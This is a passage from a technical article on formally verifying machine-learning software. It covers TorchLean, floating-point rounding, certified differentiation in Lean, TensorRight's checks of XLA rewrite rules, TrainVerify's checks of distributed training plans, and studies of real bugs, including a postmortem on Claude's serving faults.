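| CROWN with imported settings | Lean | 6 | 14.21 |
| Optimized CROWN | Outside solver, CPU | 13 | 8.39 |
| Optimized CROWN | Outside solver, GPU | 13 | 7.67 |

The outside solver did more than twice as well, but its answers count as TorchLean results only after the Lean program has checked them. Even the Lean results are weaker than kernel-checked theorems, because those runs used ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, which the kernel can't check.

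Another test used a classifier with a single linear layer on 360 images of digits. It classified 349 correctly, and for 318 the checker confirmed that changing each input value by up to 0.02 could not change the answer. Each check took about 0.03 milliseconds. The models are small, and George and colleagues present the tests as a demonstration of the shared graph, not as competition for specialized verifiers.

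### The floating-point gap

A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 binary digits of precision, so above 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 it can represent only even whole numbers. Adding 1 to 2²⁴ gives a result halfway between two representable numbers, and the standard rule rounds it back down to 2²⁴. The sum (2²⁴ + 1) + 1 is therefore 16,777,216, while 2²⁴ + (1 + 1) is 16,777,218. A GPU divides long sums among many processors, and the order in which it combines the parts can depend on the hardware, the library and sometimes the timing of the run.

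Floating-point rounding can make a proved claim about a network false in practice. Suppose a classifier gives class B a score of 1 and class A a score of 2²⁴ + 1 + 1 − 2²⁴. Over the real numbers, A scores 2 and wins on every input, so the classifier is perfectly robust. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding from left to right gives A a score of 0, so B wins, while adding the two ones first gives 2, so A wins. The proof that A always wins is valid over the real numbers, but whether it holds for the deployed network depends on the order of addition.

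Researchers have exploited this gap on actual verifiers. In earlier work that George and colleagues cite, Jia and Rinard (2020) searched for inputs on which a network broke a robustness guarantee that a verifier had issued, and showed that numerical error could refute such guarantees. In 2025, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behavior accordingly. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. The three researchers argue that bounding a network's exact output does not bound the output of the deployed network.

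TorchLean narrows the gap by including the type of arithmetic in each claim. Its *Floating Point and Native Boundaries* lists the options, including exact real numbers, real numbers rounded after every operation, a bit-by-bit definition of 32-bit arithmetic, and GPU code. A result about one of these applies to another only if a theorem or a stated assumption connects them. The bit-by-bit definition would expose the faulty classifier, because it would give class A a score of 0 if the graph specified addition from left to right. Proofs about rounding error are easier with rounded real numbers, and George and colleagues proved that this definition agrees with the bit-by-bit one for basic arithmetic as long as nothing overflows.

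Nobody has proved that a particular GPU follows either definition. Compilers may reorder sums, merge a multiplication and an addition into one step with a single rounding, or replace very small numbers with 0. The floating-point standard also leaves functions such as exp largely to software libraries, which can return slightly different results. A theorem about a deployed network therefore has to assume that the network's hardware and libraries match the definition, and engineers must test that assumption on each platform.

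Exact simulation is also slow. In one test, TorchLean searched for states in which a neural controller might violate a stability condition. The search took about 0.015 seconds in Python and 1,212 seconds with the bit-by-bit definition, roughly 80,000 times as long. For larger networks, a proved bound on the rounding error is more practical than exact simulation. For every standard floating-point format, TorchLean can now derive such bounds from an operation's Lean code.

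### A proof with every derivative

TorchLean's developers proved their differentiation procedure correct once. Shahin (2026), in *Automatic Certified Differentiation in Lean*, leaves the procedure unproved and has it produce a proof with each answer. Given a function of one variable, the procedure returns the derivative, a domain on which the derivative is valid, and a proof, which Lean's kernel checks.

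For log(3/x), the search goes as follows:

1. The outermost function is a logarithm. The library has a theorem that the derivative of log f is f′/f if f is not 0. The search records the condition 3/x ≠ 0 and still has to find the derivative of 3/x.
2. The quotient rule gives (0·x − 3·1)/x² for that derivative, with the condition x ≠ 0.
3. Combining the two gives ((0·x − 3·1)/x²)/(3/x). The program doesn't simplify this, but it equals −1/x wherever the conditions hold.
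4. The conditions become the domain, "x ≠ 0 and 3/x ≠ 0", and fill the gaps they had left in the proof.

This domain includes negative numbers, where 3/x is negative and has no real logarithm. Lean's library defines the logarithm of a negative number as the logarithm of its absolute value, and −1/x is the correct derivative of that extended function. A numerical program that uses an ordinary logarithm would instead return an error value at x = −3.

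Shahin tested the tool on 500 random functions built from arithmetic, powers, logarithms, sines, cosines and tangents. It differentiated all of them, and every proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. The median time was 0.18 seconds and the longest was 1.9 seconds. The tool is this fast because it uses an index to find the theorems relevant to each function. Without the index, the median was 2.4 seconds and 12 functions exceeded Lean's default limit on computation.

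One of the 500 certificates proved nothing, because no input satisfies its theorem's precondition. The random generator had produced a logarithm of a product with the factor 84 + (−84), which is 0, and the search recorded the condition that this product is not 0. Shahin suggests the usual safeguard, a proof that the domain contains at least one point.

The tool can't yet replace backpropagation. It handles one variable at a time, while a network's loss depends on all its parameters, and its certificates apply to exact real numbers, not floating-point arithmetic. Its advantage is that when mathematicians add a derivative theorem to Lean's library, the search can use it without any change to the tool.

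### Printing GPU code from Lean definitions

TorchLean's proofs stop at the code that runs on a GPU. *Lean 4 → MLIR → GPU* (Koonce, 2026) moves this boundary closer to the hardware. Koonce's program takes a description of a network in Lean, works out a complete training step, and prints it in StableHLO, a text format for tensor operations. A compiler such as Google's XLA then turns the text into GPU instructions.

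Koonce's *Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4*, the companion book, explains how the proofs connect to the generated code. Lean represents the backward pass as a data structure that lists the operations and how they fit together. One function interprets this structure as mathematics, and a theorem proves that the result is the correct backward rule. Another function prints one or more StableHLO operations for each item in the structure. Because both functions start from the same structure, a programmer can't rearrange the generated operations without also changing what the theorem is about. The printer has no proof. If it printed "add" for "subtract", every theorem would still hold, so Koonce runs the compiled code and compares the results with independent calculations.

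The structure includes the parameter update as well as the gradient. A program that added the gradient instead of subtracting it would fail the proof, whereas Certigrad's theorems allow that mistake.

An earlier edition of *Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4* listed 30 axioms, about 11 of which asserted that an entire layer, such as a convolution, had a correct backward rule. Koonce replaced them with proofs, and the project has had no axioms of its own since version 0.5.5 of *Lean 4 → MLIR → GPU*. The current version, 0.8.0, relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. A user still has to trust the printer, the compiler and its runtime, and the step from real numbers to 32-bit arithmetic.

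A theorem that replaces an axiom can still be uninformative. For ReLU and for a simple network that uses it, Koonce defines the backward rule as whatever Lean's library gives as the derivative, so the general correctness theorem is true by definition. If any input to ReLU is exactly 0, the library gives 0 as the derivative for the whole list of inputs. For the inputs (0, 5), this backward rule would therefore block the gradient of both entries, while the GPU code correctly passes the second one through. A separate, informative theorem shows that the GPU code's explicit rule matches the derivative when no input is exactly 0.

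Koonce has also proved bounds on rounding error for a three-layer digit classifier, assuming that each operation has a relative error of at most 2⁻²⁴ and that the exponential function's error has a known limit. A comparison with a training run shows how loose the bounds are.

| Quantity | Proved bound on the rounding error | Measured error |
|---|---|---|
| The network's output scores | 5,100 | 0.000016 |
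| The gradient of the loss with respect to those scores | 0.021 | 0.0000022 |
| One update to the last layer's weights | 1.25 | 0.0000000075 |

The theorem assumes that no weight exceeds 0.6 in size, so the bound on a single update is larger than any weight. An error of thousands in the scores could change any classification. The bounds are this large because they assume that every weight and every rounding error takes its worst value at once. They are valid, but the evidence that rounding does little harm here comes from the measurements. In 29.5 million cases, rounding never changed whether a ReLU's input was positive.

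The project shows that code with such proofs can train far larger networks than Certigrad's. Koonce's generated code has trained several standard image classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. ResNet-50 reached 77.99% accuracy, and ViT-Tiny, a small model built on attention, reached 71.61%. In all seven comparisons in the accompanying textbook, accuracy was within about 0.2 percentage points of reference versions written in JAX, Google's library for numerical computing. The runs took weeks on four consumer graphics cards. The code is mainly for teaching and research.

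### Privacy, new data and convergence

Other projects have specified parts of learning that don't involve gradients. SampCert, the Lean library whose random samplers come with proofs, deals with differential privacy, a guarantee that the output of a calculation reveals little about any one person in the data. If two datasets differ by one person, the probability of any set of outputs may differ by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε is a small number chosen in advance. For ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.11. Programs achieve this by adding random noise, and a faulty sampler can break the guarantee without producing visibly wrong answers. SampCert therefore also includes proofs that adding noise from its samplers gives the stated privacy. Amazon Web Services uses SampCert's algorithms in commercial products.

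MLCert, a research system in Coq that Bagnall and Stewart published in 2019, produces machine-checked bounds on a trained model's error rate on new data. A standard bound applies to a model tested on n examples not used in its training. If the examples are independent and come from the same source as future data, the probability that the true error rate exceeds the measured one by more than δ is at most exp(−2nδ²). With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.02, this limit is about 1 in 3,000.

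A bound based on the training examples is much weaker, because the model was trained to fit them. One simple remedy is to multiply the probability by the number of models that training could have produced. A network with 1,000 parameters of 16 bits each, far fewer parameters than most networks have, has 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible settings. Even for δ = 0.1, the bound is uninformative unless the training set has more than about 550,000 examples.

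Convergence proofs show that a repeated calculation settles on an answer. A Hopfield network, an early model of memory, consists of units with the value +1 or −1 that update one at a time. The Lean project *Hopfield Networks* formalizes these networks, and TorchLean includes the classic proof that they settle. The proof uses the facts that no update raises a quantity called the energy and that the network has only finitely many states. For two units that favor agreement, the energy is −x₁x₂. The state (1, −1) has energy 1, and updating the first unit gives (−1, −1), which has energy −1 and doesn't change again.

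George and colleagues also prove a central fact about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. Many methods estimate the value of each state, meaning the total reward a program can expect from there, with each reward's weight multiplied by a factor γ below 1 for every step of delay. The Bellman update recalculates each state's value from the immediate reward and the values of the states that may follow. They prove that one update shrinks the largest difference between any two sets of estimates to at most γ times its previous size. With γ = 0.9, 44 updates reduce the largest error to less than 1% of what it was. This result assumes that the program knows the rules of its environment and updates every state exactly. Reinforcement learning often estimates values with a neural network trained on sampled experience, and the theorem doesn't guarantee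 that such training converges.

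## Checking compiler rewrites and distributed training plans

Selsam and colleagues and the TorchLean team wrote new programs with proofs in mind. Most models are trained with existing software that large teams wrote without proofs and keep changing. Rewriting it in a proof assistant would be an enormous task. Two tools from 2025 leave that software in place and check particular transformations it performs. TensorRight proves rewrite rules from Google's XLA compiler, and each proof covers every use of the rule. TrainVerify applies translation validation to large training runs, checking that one plan for dividing the work among many devices computes the same thing as the original model. Both tools use an SMT solver, a program that automatically tries to prove a formula or find a counterexample but may fail to do either.

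### A rule that works for lists but not for tables

XLA's algebraic simplifier replaces pieces of a computation graph with equivalents that need less computation. In *TensorRight*, Arora, Lu and colleagues (2025) counted 175 rewrite rules in the simplifier. Its developers relied on unit tests and kept some rules narrower than necessary for fear of introducing bugs.

Most of these rules should hold for tensors of any size and any rank (number of axes). A list has rank 1 and a table has rank 2. Proving a rule at one rank is not enough, as Arora and colleagues show with a faulty rule. The left side of the rule keeps the first half of every axis of a tensor Y, rounded up, and the right side keeps every second entry along every axis. Both sides then set to zero every entry whose indices are all at least 1, counting from 0.

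For the list (1, 2, 3, 4, 5), the left side keeps (1, 2, 3) and the right side keeps (1, 3, 5). After the overwriting, both are (1, 0, 0). The two sides agree for every list, because only the first entry survives and both sides keep it. The result is different for a table with the rows (1, 2, 3), (4, 5, 6) and (7, 8, 9):

| Step | Left side | Right side |
|---|---|---|
| Keep part of the table | (1, 2), (4, 5) | (1, 3), (7, 9) |
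| Overwrite entries whose indices are both at least 1 | (1, 2), (4, 0) | (1, 3), (7, 0) |

The zeros now cover only the bottom right corner, so the rest of the first row and first column is not zeroed, and the two sides differ there. A tool that checked only lists would have accepted this rule, even though it is wrong at every higher rank.

### Reducing infinitely many ranks to a few

Nobody can check a rule separately at every tensor rank (number of axes). Arora and colleagues proved that each rule in TensorRight's language has a bound such that if the rule holds at every rank up to the bound, it holds at all ranks. They did this by showing how to turn any counterexample with many axes into one with few.

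The faulty rule shows how this works. At a position a, which is a list of indices, the left side is 0 if every index is at least 1, and Y[a] otherwise. The right side is 0 under the same condition, and Y[2a] otherwise. Suppose the two sides differ at some position in a tensor with 50 axes. Two things must be true there:

1. The condition fails, so the index on at least one axis is 0.
2. The two sides read different entries of Y, so a and 2a differ on at least one axis.

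If we keep one axis of each kind and delete the other 48, the condition still fails and the two sides still read different entries, so they can still disagree. Every counterexample therefore leads to one with two axes, and checking ranks 1 and 2 is enough. Checking rank 1 alone would not be enough, because a single index cannot be both 0 and different from its double.

The general bound is likewise the number of conditions plus the number of pairs of different reads from the same tensor, with a minimum of 1. For example, a rule with two conditions and three different reads from one tensor has a bound of 2 + 3 = 5, because three reads form three pairs. A rule's preconditions don't add to the count, because each constrains every axis separately and so still holds after some axes are removed. If axes have different roles, as in a matrix product that sums over some and keeps others, TensorRight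 computes a bound for each group of axes and checks every combination of ranks.

The bound can be higher than necessary. For example, it is 2 for a rule that merges two successive padding steps, although checking rank 1 would be enough. This rarely matters, since 110 of the 115 rules TensorRight proved needed only one case.

Each case still has to cover tensors of every size. TensorRight describes a tensor to the solver as an unknown function from positions to values, and each axis size as an unknown whole number. If the solver proves that the two sides of the rewrite agree at an arbitrary position, they agree at all positions for all sizes.

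### The padding rule that XLA's developers left incomplete

A convolution slides a small window of weights along its input. In the XLA compiler, it can first add zeros at the ends of the input and between its entries. If a graph pads a tensor and then applies a convolution, the compiler can remove the padding step and have the convolution add all the zeros. XLA does this only if neither step inserts anything between entries. The developers wrote in a comment that they had chosen not to think through the remaining cases.

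Suppose the padding step adds l zeros at the start and i zeros between neighbors. The convolution then multiplies the spacing between entries by d and adds p more zeros at the start. A single convolution that does all of this needs

starting zeros = p + d·l, and spacing = d + d·i

with the same formula for zeros at the end as at the start. Take the input (a, b) with l = 1, i = 1, d = 2 and p = 3. The padding step gives (0, a, 0, b). Doubling the spacing gives (0, 0, a, 0, 0, 0, b), and the last three zeros bring the total before a to five. The formulas give the same answer directly: 3 + 2·1 = 5 zeros at the start, and a spacing of 2 + 2·1 = 4, which leaves three zeros between a and b. A programmer who simply added p and l would get four zeros at the start, one too few.

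TensorRight proved the general rule without the two restrictions. If d = 1 and i = 0, the formulas reduce to the ones XLA already uses. With an automatic prover, developers can try a formula they are unsure of and get either a proof or, often, a counterexample that shows what is wrong with it.

### How much of XLA TensorRight covers

Arora and colleagues tried all 175 rules in TensorRight and in two earlier systems, TASO and PET, which look for faster equivalents of parts of a network and check them. The table shows how many rules each system could express, with the number it verified in brackets.

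| Kind of rule | In XLA | TensorRight | TASO | PET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple arithmetic on matching entries | 56 | 46 (45) | 11 (5) | 11 (11) |
| Exponentials, powers and similar functions | 10 | 1 (1) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Sums over an axis, as in matrix products | 22 | 20 (17) | 0 (0) | 2 (0) |
| Changes of layout, such as reshaping | 29 | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 2 (2) |
| Others | 58 | 54 (52) | 3 (1) | 3 (3) |
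| Total | 175 | 121 (115) | 14 (6) | 18 (16) |

The numbers in brackets have different meanings. TensorRight's results hold for every rank and size. TASO derives its rules from axioms checked only on small tensors of fixed sizes, and eight of the 14 rules it could express would have needed new axioms. PET evaluates expressions at selected positions and gives a statistical guarantee, but only for expressions that are linear in their inputs and for tensors of a fixed rank and size. Neither TASO nor PET supports preconditions, which 61 of XLA's rules have. The comparison also favors TensorRight because its operations are modeled on XLA's.

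TensorRight proved 108 of the rules in under a second each, and the slowest took 23 seconds. It found no counterexample to the six rules that it could express but not prove. The solver ran out of time on three of them, and the other three need laws about sums that TensorRight doesn't have yet. Rules with sums also need help from the user. For 13 of 17 such rules, the user has to suggest which terms on one side match which terms on the other. For the remaining four, the user has to complete that part of the proof.

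The largest gap is reshaping, such as turning a 2-by-6 table into a 3-by-4 one. Reshaping takes a tensor's entries in order and arranges them in a new shape, so the axes are no longer independent and the argument that relies on deleting them one by one fails.

Researchers have proved rules of this kind in Coq. In 2022, Chlipala and three colleagues published proofs about ATL, a small tensor language, that cover reshapes and tensors of any shape. In 2024 they published a verified compiler for a functional tensor language. People had to guide those proofs, whereas TensorRight needs little more than the rule itself. But Coq users can rely on a small kernel to check each proof, while TensorRight users have to trust the solver, the program that generates its formulas, and a theorem about bounds that Arora and colleagues proved on paper.

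TensorRight's user also has to trust that the proved rule matches the one in the compiler. Arora and colleagues rewrote XLA's rules in their own language, and the proofs don't cover the C++ code that applies the rules in XLA. If that code omitted a precondition that their version includes, the proof would still be valid, but XLA would have a bug.

### When devices have to combine their work

A large language model is too big to train on one device. Engineers give different training examples to different groups of devices, split individual tensors within a group, and assign successive layers to different groups. The devices must then exchange the right values at the right moments. For *TrainVerify*, Lu, Miao and colleagues (2025) searched the code histories and bug reports of three training frameworks for bugs specific to this division of work. They found 26 in Megatron-LM, 28 in DeepSpeed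 and 25 in nnScaler. About two-thirds of the 79 bugs involved splitting or transforming an operation incorrectly, a third involved communication between devices, and nine involved scheduling. Some had more than one cause.

As an example of a missing communication step, suppose a gradient is g₁w₁ + g₂w₂, where g₁ = 1, w₁ = 3, g₂ = 2 and w₂ = 2. The gradient is then 3 + 4 = 7. If each of two devices computes one product, one holds 3 and the other holds 4. They should then perform an all-reduce, which adds the values held by a group of devices and gives every device the total, so that both continue with 7. If the code skips the all-reduce, each device continues with only its own product, and the program doesn't crash because 3 and 4 have the same shape as 7.

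An all-reduce over the wrong group also raises no error. If the group includes two extra devices, which hold 5 and 1 for a different set of training examples, all four devices continue with a sum of 13, when the first two should have 7.

### Why numerical tests struggle to find these bugs

The obvious way to test a distributed training plan is to run the same training step on one device and on several, then compare the results. Testers have to allow some difference to avoid many false alarms, because splitting the work changes the order of addition, and therefore the rounding, even in correct runs.

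That allowance can hide a bug. Suppose two devices compute gradients of 2.98 and 3.02 from their own halves of the training examples and should replace both with the average, 3.00. If the all-reduce that computes this average is missing, each value is wrong by less than 1%, and a test that allows a 1% difference passes. The two copies of the model then slowly drift apart. Lu and colleagues point out that a missing average can look like the effect of using less precise numbers, so an engineer who notices the discrepancy may still blame rounding.

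Size also makes testing difficult, because a model that needs thousands of devices cannot run on one, so testers have no single-device run to compare with the full run. They can test a smaller version, but some bugs appear only at full scale or with particular combinations of settings.

An earlier version of Lu and colleagues' paper describes a bug in Megatron-LM that depended on such a combination. When Megatron-LM split long texts among c devices, it multiplied the loss by c to offset a later division by the number of devices. An optional setting made the code divide by the number of tokens instead, but the code still multiplied by c, so the gradients were c times too large. The bug remained in the code for more than eight months, and after someone reported it, users and developers took about ten days to find the cause.

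### How TrainVerify checks a plan

TrainVerify takes the single-device model as its specification. It checks that the plan for many devices computes the same values for every input, treating all numbers as exact real numbers so that rounding can't cause a false alarm. It does this in five steps:

1. **Build two graphs.** The framework nnScaler produces one computation graph for a single device and another for all the devices. TrainVerify extends both to cover a whole training step, including backpropagation and the parameter update.
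2. **Replace numbers with symbols.** Every entry of every tensor becomes an unknown real number, and every operation becomes a formula. In the example above, the first device holds g₁w₁ instead of 3.
3. **Record how tensors are split.** For each tensor in the single-device graph, a record called its lineage lists the matching pieces in the plan and how they fit together. The pieces may be parts to place side by side, terms to add, or identical copies.
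4. **Divide the graphs into stages.** TrainVerify cuts both graphs at tensors that have a lineage. For each stage, it assumes that the inputs match and tries to prove that the outputs match.
5. **Shrink the tensors.** Within each stage, it replaces large tensors with small ones that go through the same operations.

Lineage turns "the plan is right" into equations the solver can check. Before the all-reduce, the two devices' values should add up to the full gradient, and g₁w₁ + g₂w₂ does. After it, each device should hold a copy of the full gradient. If the all-reduce is missing, the first device still holds g₁w₁, and the solver can easily find numbers for which this is wrong. If every symbol equals 1, the device holds 1 instead of 2. A numerical test in which g₂ happened to be 0 would miss the error.

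Dividing the graph into stages keeps the formulas short. The outputs of one stage are the inputs of later ones, so if every stage passes, the two whole graphs are equivalent. The assumption in step 4 is not circular, because the graphs have no loops and the check begins from the same inputs. TrainVerify can check many stages at once, and if one fails, the user knows roughly where the bug is.

Shrinking the tensors makes the largest models manageable. Multiplying a 256-by-1,024 matrix by a 1,024-by-1,024 matrix involves about 1.6 million entries across the inputs and the result, but the same formula gives every entry of the result, so a few entries can stand in for the rest. TrainVerify looks for the smallest shapes that still fit together and preserve each operation. For example, the axis that a matrix product sums over must keep at least two entries. With only one, there would be nothing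 to add, and a missing all-reduce would not change the result.

### Large plans and real bugs

Lu and colleagues checked plans for several sizes of Meta's Llama 3 and of DeepSeek-V3. The earlier version of their paper reported longer times, measured on a different machine with an earlier algorithm.

| Model and number of parameters | Devices in the plan | Hours | Hours in the earlier version |
|---|---|---|---|
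| Llama 3, 8 billion | 512 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 512 | 2.4 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3, 405 billion | 8,192 | 8.0 | 47 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 16 billion | 128 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 236 billion | 512 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion | 2,048 | 9.0 | 31 |

The published times come from one machine with 32 processor cores and 1.34 terabytes of memory. Nine hours is short compared with the two or three months it takes to train such models, and engineers could run the check during training. Larger tensors add almost nothing to the time because of the shrinking step. The time grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers and the number of pieces the plan splits the work into, and faster for the most finely divided plans. The most similar earlier tool that Lu and colleagues cite handled networks with at most two layers.

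These results show that the method can handle plans of this size, but they don't certify the software that trained the actual models. Lu and colleagues generated the plans with nnScaler, and their plan for the largest DeepSeek model only approximates the one DeepSeek used.

To test whether TrainVerify finds bugs, Lu and colleagues chose 14 of the 79 real bugs from the three frameworks and recreated them in nnScaler or directly in its plans, using the smallest Llama model on eight devices. TrainVerify detected all 14, each in under a minute. Simple preliminary checks caught four, two because a step needed a value that nothing had produced yet and two because shapes didn't match. The equivalence check caught the other ten. This is good evidence that the tool works on the kinds of bug it was designed for, but it does not give a detection rate for all 79, because Lu and colleagues selected the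 cases and TrainVerify does not cover bugs in how devices manage memory.

TrainVerify also found three new kinds of fault in nnScaler, and nnScaler's developers confirmed them. One kind produced wrong results because, under some plans, nnScaler's example code split a text between devices but not the table that marks each word's position. If two devices shared a text of eight words, the second would treat words five to eight as words one to four. The other two kinds broke nnScaler's rules for building graphs but had not changed the results in the cases examined.

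### What a user of TrainVerify has to trust

The single-device model is the specification, so TrainVerify will approve a plan that reproduces the model's mistakes. If the programmer capped the loss instead of the gradients, as in Karpathy's example, the plan will cap the loss on every device. nnScaler produces both the single-device graph and the plan's graph, so if it misread the original program in the same way for both, the graphs could still match.

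In their slides, Lu and colleagues state that incorrect lineage can cause a false alarm but never let a wrong plan pass. This is convincing for tensors in the middle of a graph, because a later step that used a piece incorrectly would fail its own check, but less so for the final outputs, which no later step uses. Suppose the all-reduce is missing at the end and the lineage wrongly lists the devices' values, 3 and 4, as terms to add. They do add up to 7, so the check would pass, although each device would go on to use only its own value.

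Engineers sometimes use a plan that is only approximately equivalent to the original. For example, in models that divide their work among experts, a plan may limit the selection to experts on certain machines to reduce communication. TrainVerify lets the user substitute the exact calculation for the approximate one during the check. The result then applies to a slightly different plan from the one that will run, and the user has to judge whether the difference matters.

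The remaining trusted parts are the solver, the roughly 500 lines of hand-written formulas for 40 operations, and everything that carries out the plan, including the communication libraries and the GPU code. Lu and colleagues point to GPUVerify and GKLEE, two tools from 2012 that look for errors in such code. More recent proofs come closer to covering this code but still don't. For example, TorchLean's bound on the rounding error of FlashAttention covers the algorithm but not the GPU program.

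TrainVerify should detect one of the faults that Amazon's Plumbline found, in which a framework combined gradients twice, if it has the plan as a graph. The resulting gradient differs from the single-device gradient for almost any input. TrainVerify would not detect the swapped rows and columns in gpt-oss-20b, because the plan would be correct for the wrong parameters. It would also miss updates lost to rounding, because it uses exact arithmetic, which has no rounding. TrainVerify also needs a framework that produces a graph with lineage. Megatron-LM, where Lu and colleagues counted 26 bugs, defines its parallel training in ordinary code, so TrainVerify can't yet check it directly.

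### A gap in the shape-reduction theorem

TrainVerify's solver checks small tensors, and a theorem has to extend the result to full-sized ones. The theorem covers functions that compute every output entry with the same formula and read input positions that change at a constant rate from one output to the next. In the earlier version, Lu and colleagues claimed that two such functions agree everywhere if they agree at a single output position for all inputs. This is false, because a function that returns a table unchanged and one that swaps its rows and columns agree at the top left entry but not in general.

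The published version requires agreement at every position whose indices are all 0 or 1. This rules out the exchanged table but is still not enough. Consider two functions that turn a list x into another list:

| Output position | x[2i] + x[1] | x[i] + x[i + 1] |
|---|---|---|
| i = 0 | x[0] + x[1] | x[0] + x[1] |
| i = 1 | x[2] + x[1] | x[1] + x[2] |
| i = 2 | x[4] + x[1] | x[2] + x[3] |

Both functions fit the theorem's definitions. They agree at positions 0 and 1 for every input but differ at position 2. The published proof sketch assumes that the terms of the two sums match in the same order at every position. Here the first terms match at position 0, but at position 1 the first term of each sum matches the second term of the other.

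A companion theorem lets TrainVerify shorten long sums. The theorem covers operations that combine entries two at a time, such as addition, but not averages, because the formula for an average depends on the number of entries. Code that always divided by 2 would average two entries correctly but give the wrong average for eight.

Neither example shows that TrainVerify has approved a wrong plan. A framework is unlikely to turn one of these sums into the other by mistake, and the 14 recreated bugs were all visible in small tensors. But for full-sized models, the guarantee depends partly on a theorem and partly on how ordinary training code behaves. A proof assistant would have rejected the faulty step.

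For sums of two terms along one axis, checking a third position would be enough to show that the sums match at every position. At each position checked, the terms match in either the same order or the opposite order, so at least two of the three positions must share an order. If two formulas change at a constant rate and agree at two positions, they agree at all of them.

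## Bugs in learning software and in software proved correct

Bugs recorded in deployed software are a better guide to what proofs would catch than the 14 bugs that Lu and colleagues chose for testing TrainVerify. Some were in learning code that nobody had proved correct, and a reader can ask which specification would have ruled out each one. Others were found in software after its developers had proved at least part of it correct.

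### What the bug studies counted

The broadest counts of bugs in deep learning software are several years old. In *A Comprehensive Study on Deep Learning Bug Characteristics* (2019), Islam and colleagues examined 2,716 posts on Stack Overflow, a programmers' forum, and 500 bug fixes on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Mistakes in data and program logic made up more than 48% of the bugs. More than 43% came from unsuitable model parameters or an inefficient network structure.

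Humbatova and colleagues examined 1,059 items from the same two sites and interviewed 20 researchers and practitioners for *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (2020). They sorted the faults by whether they concerned the model, its tensors and inputs, the training process, the GPU or calls to the library. They then surveyed 21 other developers about 15 kinds of fault, and at least half of the developers had run into each of 13 kinds. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Compiler Bugs* (2021), by Shen and colleagues, covers 603 bugs from three compilers. Nearly 20% of the bugs involved types, especially the types of tensors.

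None of these studies set out to count how many bugs would have violated a specification, but their categories allow a rough answer.

| Kind of bug | What a proof could do |
|---|---|
| Tensors with the wrong shapes | Types like TorchLean's reject these before the program runs |
| A wrong formula, mask or order of axes | The proof fails, if the specification states the intended calculation independently |
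| An unsuitable learning rate or network | Nothing, because the code does what its author asked |
| Wrong labels or badly prepared data | A proof can cover the code that prepares the data, but not whether a label is true |
| Running too slowly or out of memory | Nothing, unless the specification limits time and memory |

George and colleagues, who cite all three studies, point out that bugs in the second row can also undermine verification. If somebody exports a network with the wrong attention mask and then proves it robust, the proof is valid but applies to a network nobody meant to use.

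Counts like these probably miss many silent bugs, because people report only what they notice. In the comments on *Avoiding bugs in machine learning code*, Kuhn worries about formulas that are almost right. His example is boosting, which combines many weak predictors into a strong one. A small mistake makes each weak predictor slightly weaker, but the combination still works. More recent counts, such as Lu and colleagues' 79 bugs and the 61 problems that Amazon's Plumbline found, come from people who went looking for faults in training frameworks.

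### An average of averages

A GPU often lacks the memory to process a large batch of texts at once. Programmers then use gradient accumulation, in which the program splits the batch into pieces, computes a gradient for each, and combines the gradients before updating the parameters. The result should be the same as for the whole batch. In October 2024 the developers of Unsloth, a library for adapting language models, publicized an error in this step that also affected other training software, including Hugging Face's widely used Transformers library.

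The loss of a language model is usually an average over tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The faulty code averaged the loss within each piece and then averaged the results, which gives tokens in short pieces too much weight. Suppose one piece has a single token with a loss of 4, and another has three tokens with a loss of 1 each. The mean over all four tokens is 7/4 = 1.75, but the mean of the two averages is (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5, because the single token gets a weight of 1/2 instead of 1/4 and each of the others gets 1/6.

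A one-line specification excludes this error: the accumulated gradient equals the gradient of the mean loss over all tokens in the batch. If two pieces have n₁ and n₂ tokens, with mean gradients g₁ and g₂, an attempted proof would stall at

(g₁ + g₂)/2 = (n₁g₁ + n₂g₂)/(n₁ + n₂)

The two sides differ by (n₂ − n₁)(g₁ − g₂)/(2(n₁ + n₂)). This is zero if the pieces have the same number of tokens, so a test on texts of equal length would pass, just as the faulty softplus gradient passed at x = 0.

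Proving backpropagation correct would not have exposed the error. The faulty code computed the correct gradient of the wrong loss, which is consistent with both Certigrad's theorem and TorchLean's. The wrong loss could even be a reasonable choice, since a researcher might want every text to count equally whatever its length. "The mean loss" is ambiguous, so anyone writing the specification has to decide what the mean is taken over.

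### Three faults in Claude's servers

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes bugs that made its Claude models' responses worse in August and early September. The bugs were in the software that runs trained models, but training pipelines use some of the same components, including the XLA compiler. The table lists the extent of each fault, as reported by InfoQ (2025), and a specification that would exclude it. TPUs are Google's AI chips, and a context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once.

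| Fault | Extent | Specification |
|---|---|---|
| A routing error sent requests to servers set up for a different context window | 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on August 31 | Every request goes to a server with the right configuration |
| A wrong setting on TPU servers corrupted the output | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 on August 25–28, Sonnet 4 from August 25 to September 2 | The server's probabilities match the model's, up to a stated rounding error |
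| A compiler bug disrupted the choice of the next token | Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks | No token that the program discards is more probable than one it keeps |

The first two specifications are easy to state, but whether a system meets them depends partly on settings that engineers enter when they deploy it. A theorem about the routing code would probably apply only if the list of servers and their settings is accurate, which someone would still have to check on the live system.

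The third fault was in the code that chooses each token. This code finds the k most probable tokens and picks among them at random. Anthropic's engineers already knew of one problem with it. The compiler ran some steps in 16-bit arithmetic and others in 32-bit, so the most probable token sometimes vanished. In a simplified example, the best token scores 1.002, which the 16-bit format rounds to 1. If one step finds the highest score in 32 bits, and a later step keeps only tokens whose 16-bit score is at least 1.002, the later step discards every token.

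In August the engineers replaced their workaround for this with what they thought was a proper fix, which exposed a second bug, in XLA's approximate top-k operation. The operation is faster than an exact search because it is allowed to miss a few of the top tokens. According to the postmortem, it sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The behavior also changed with unrelated details, such as whether a debugging tool was running.

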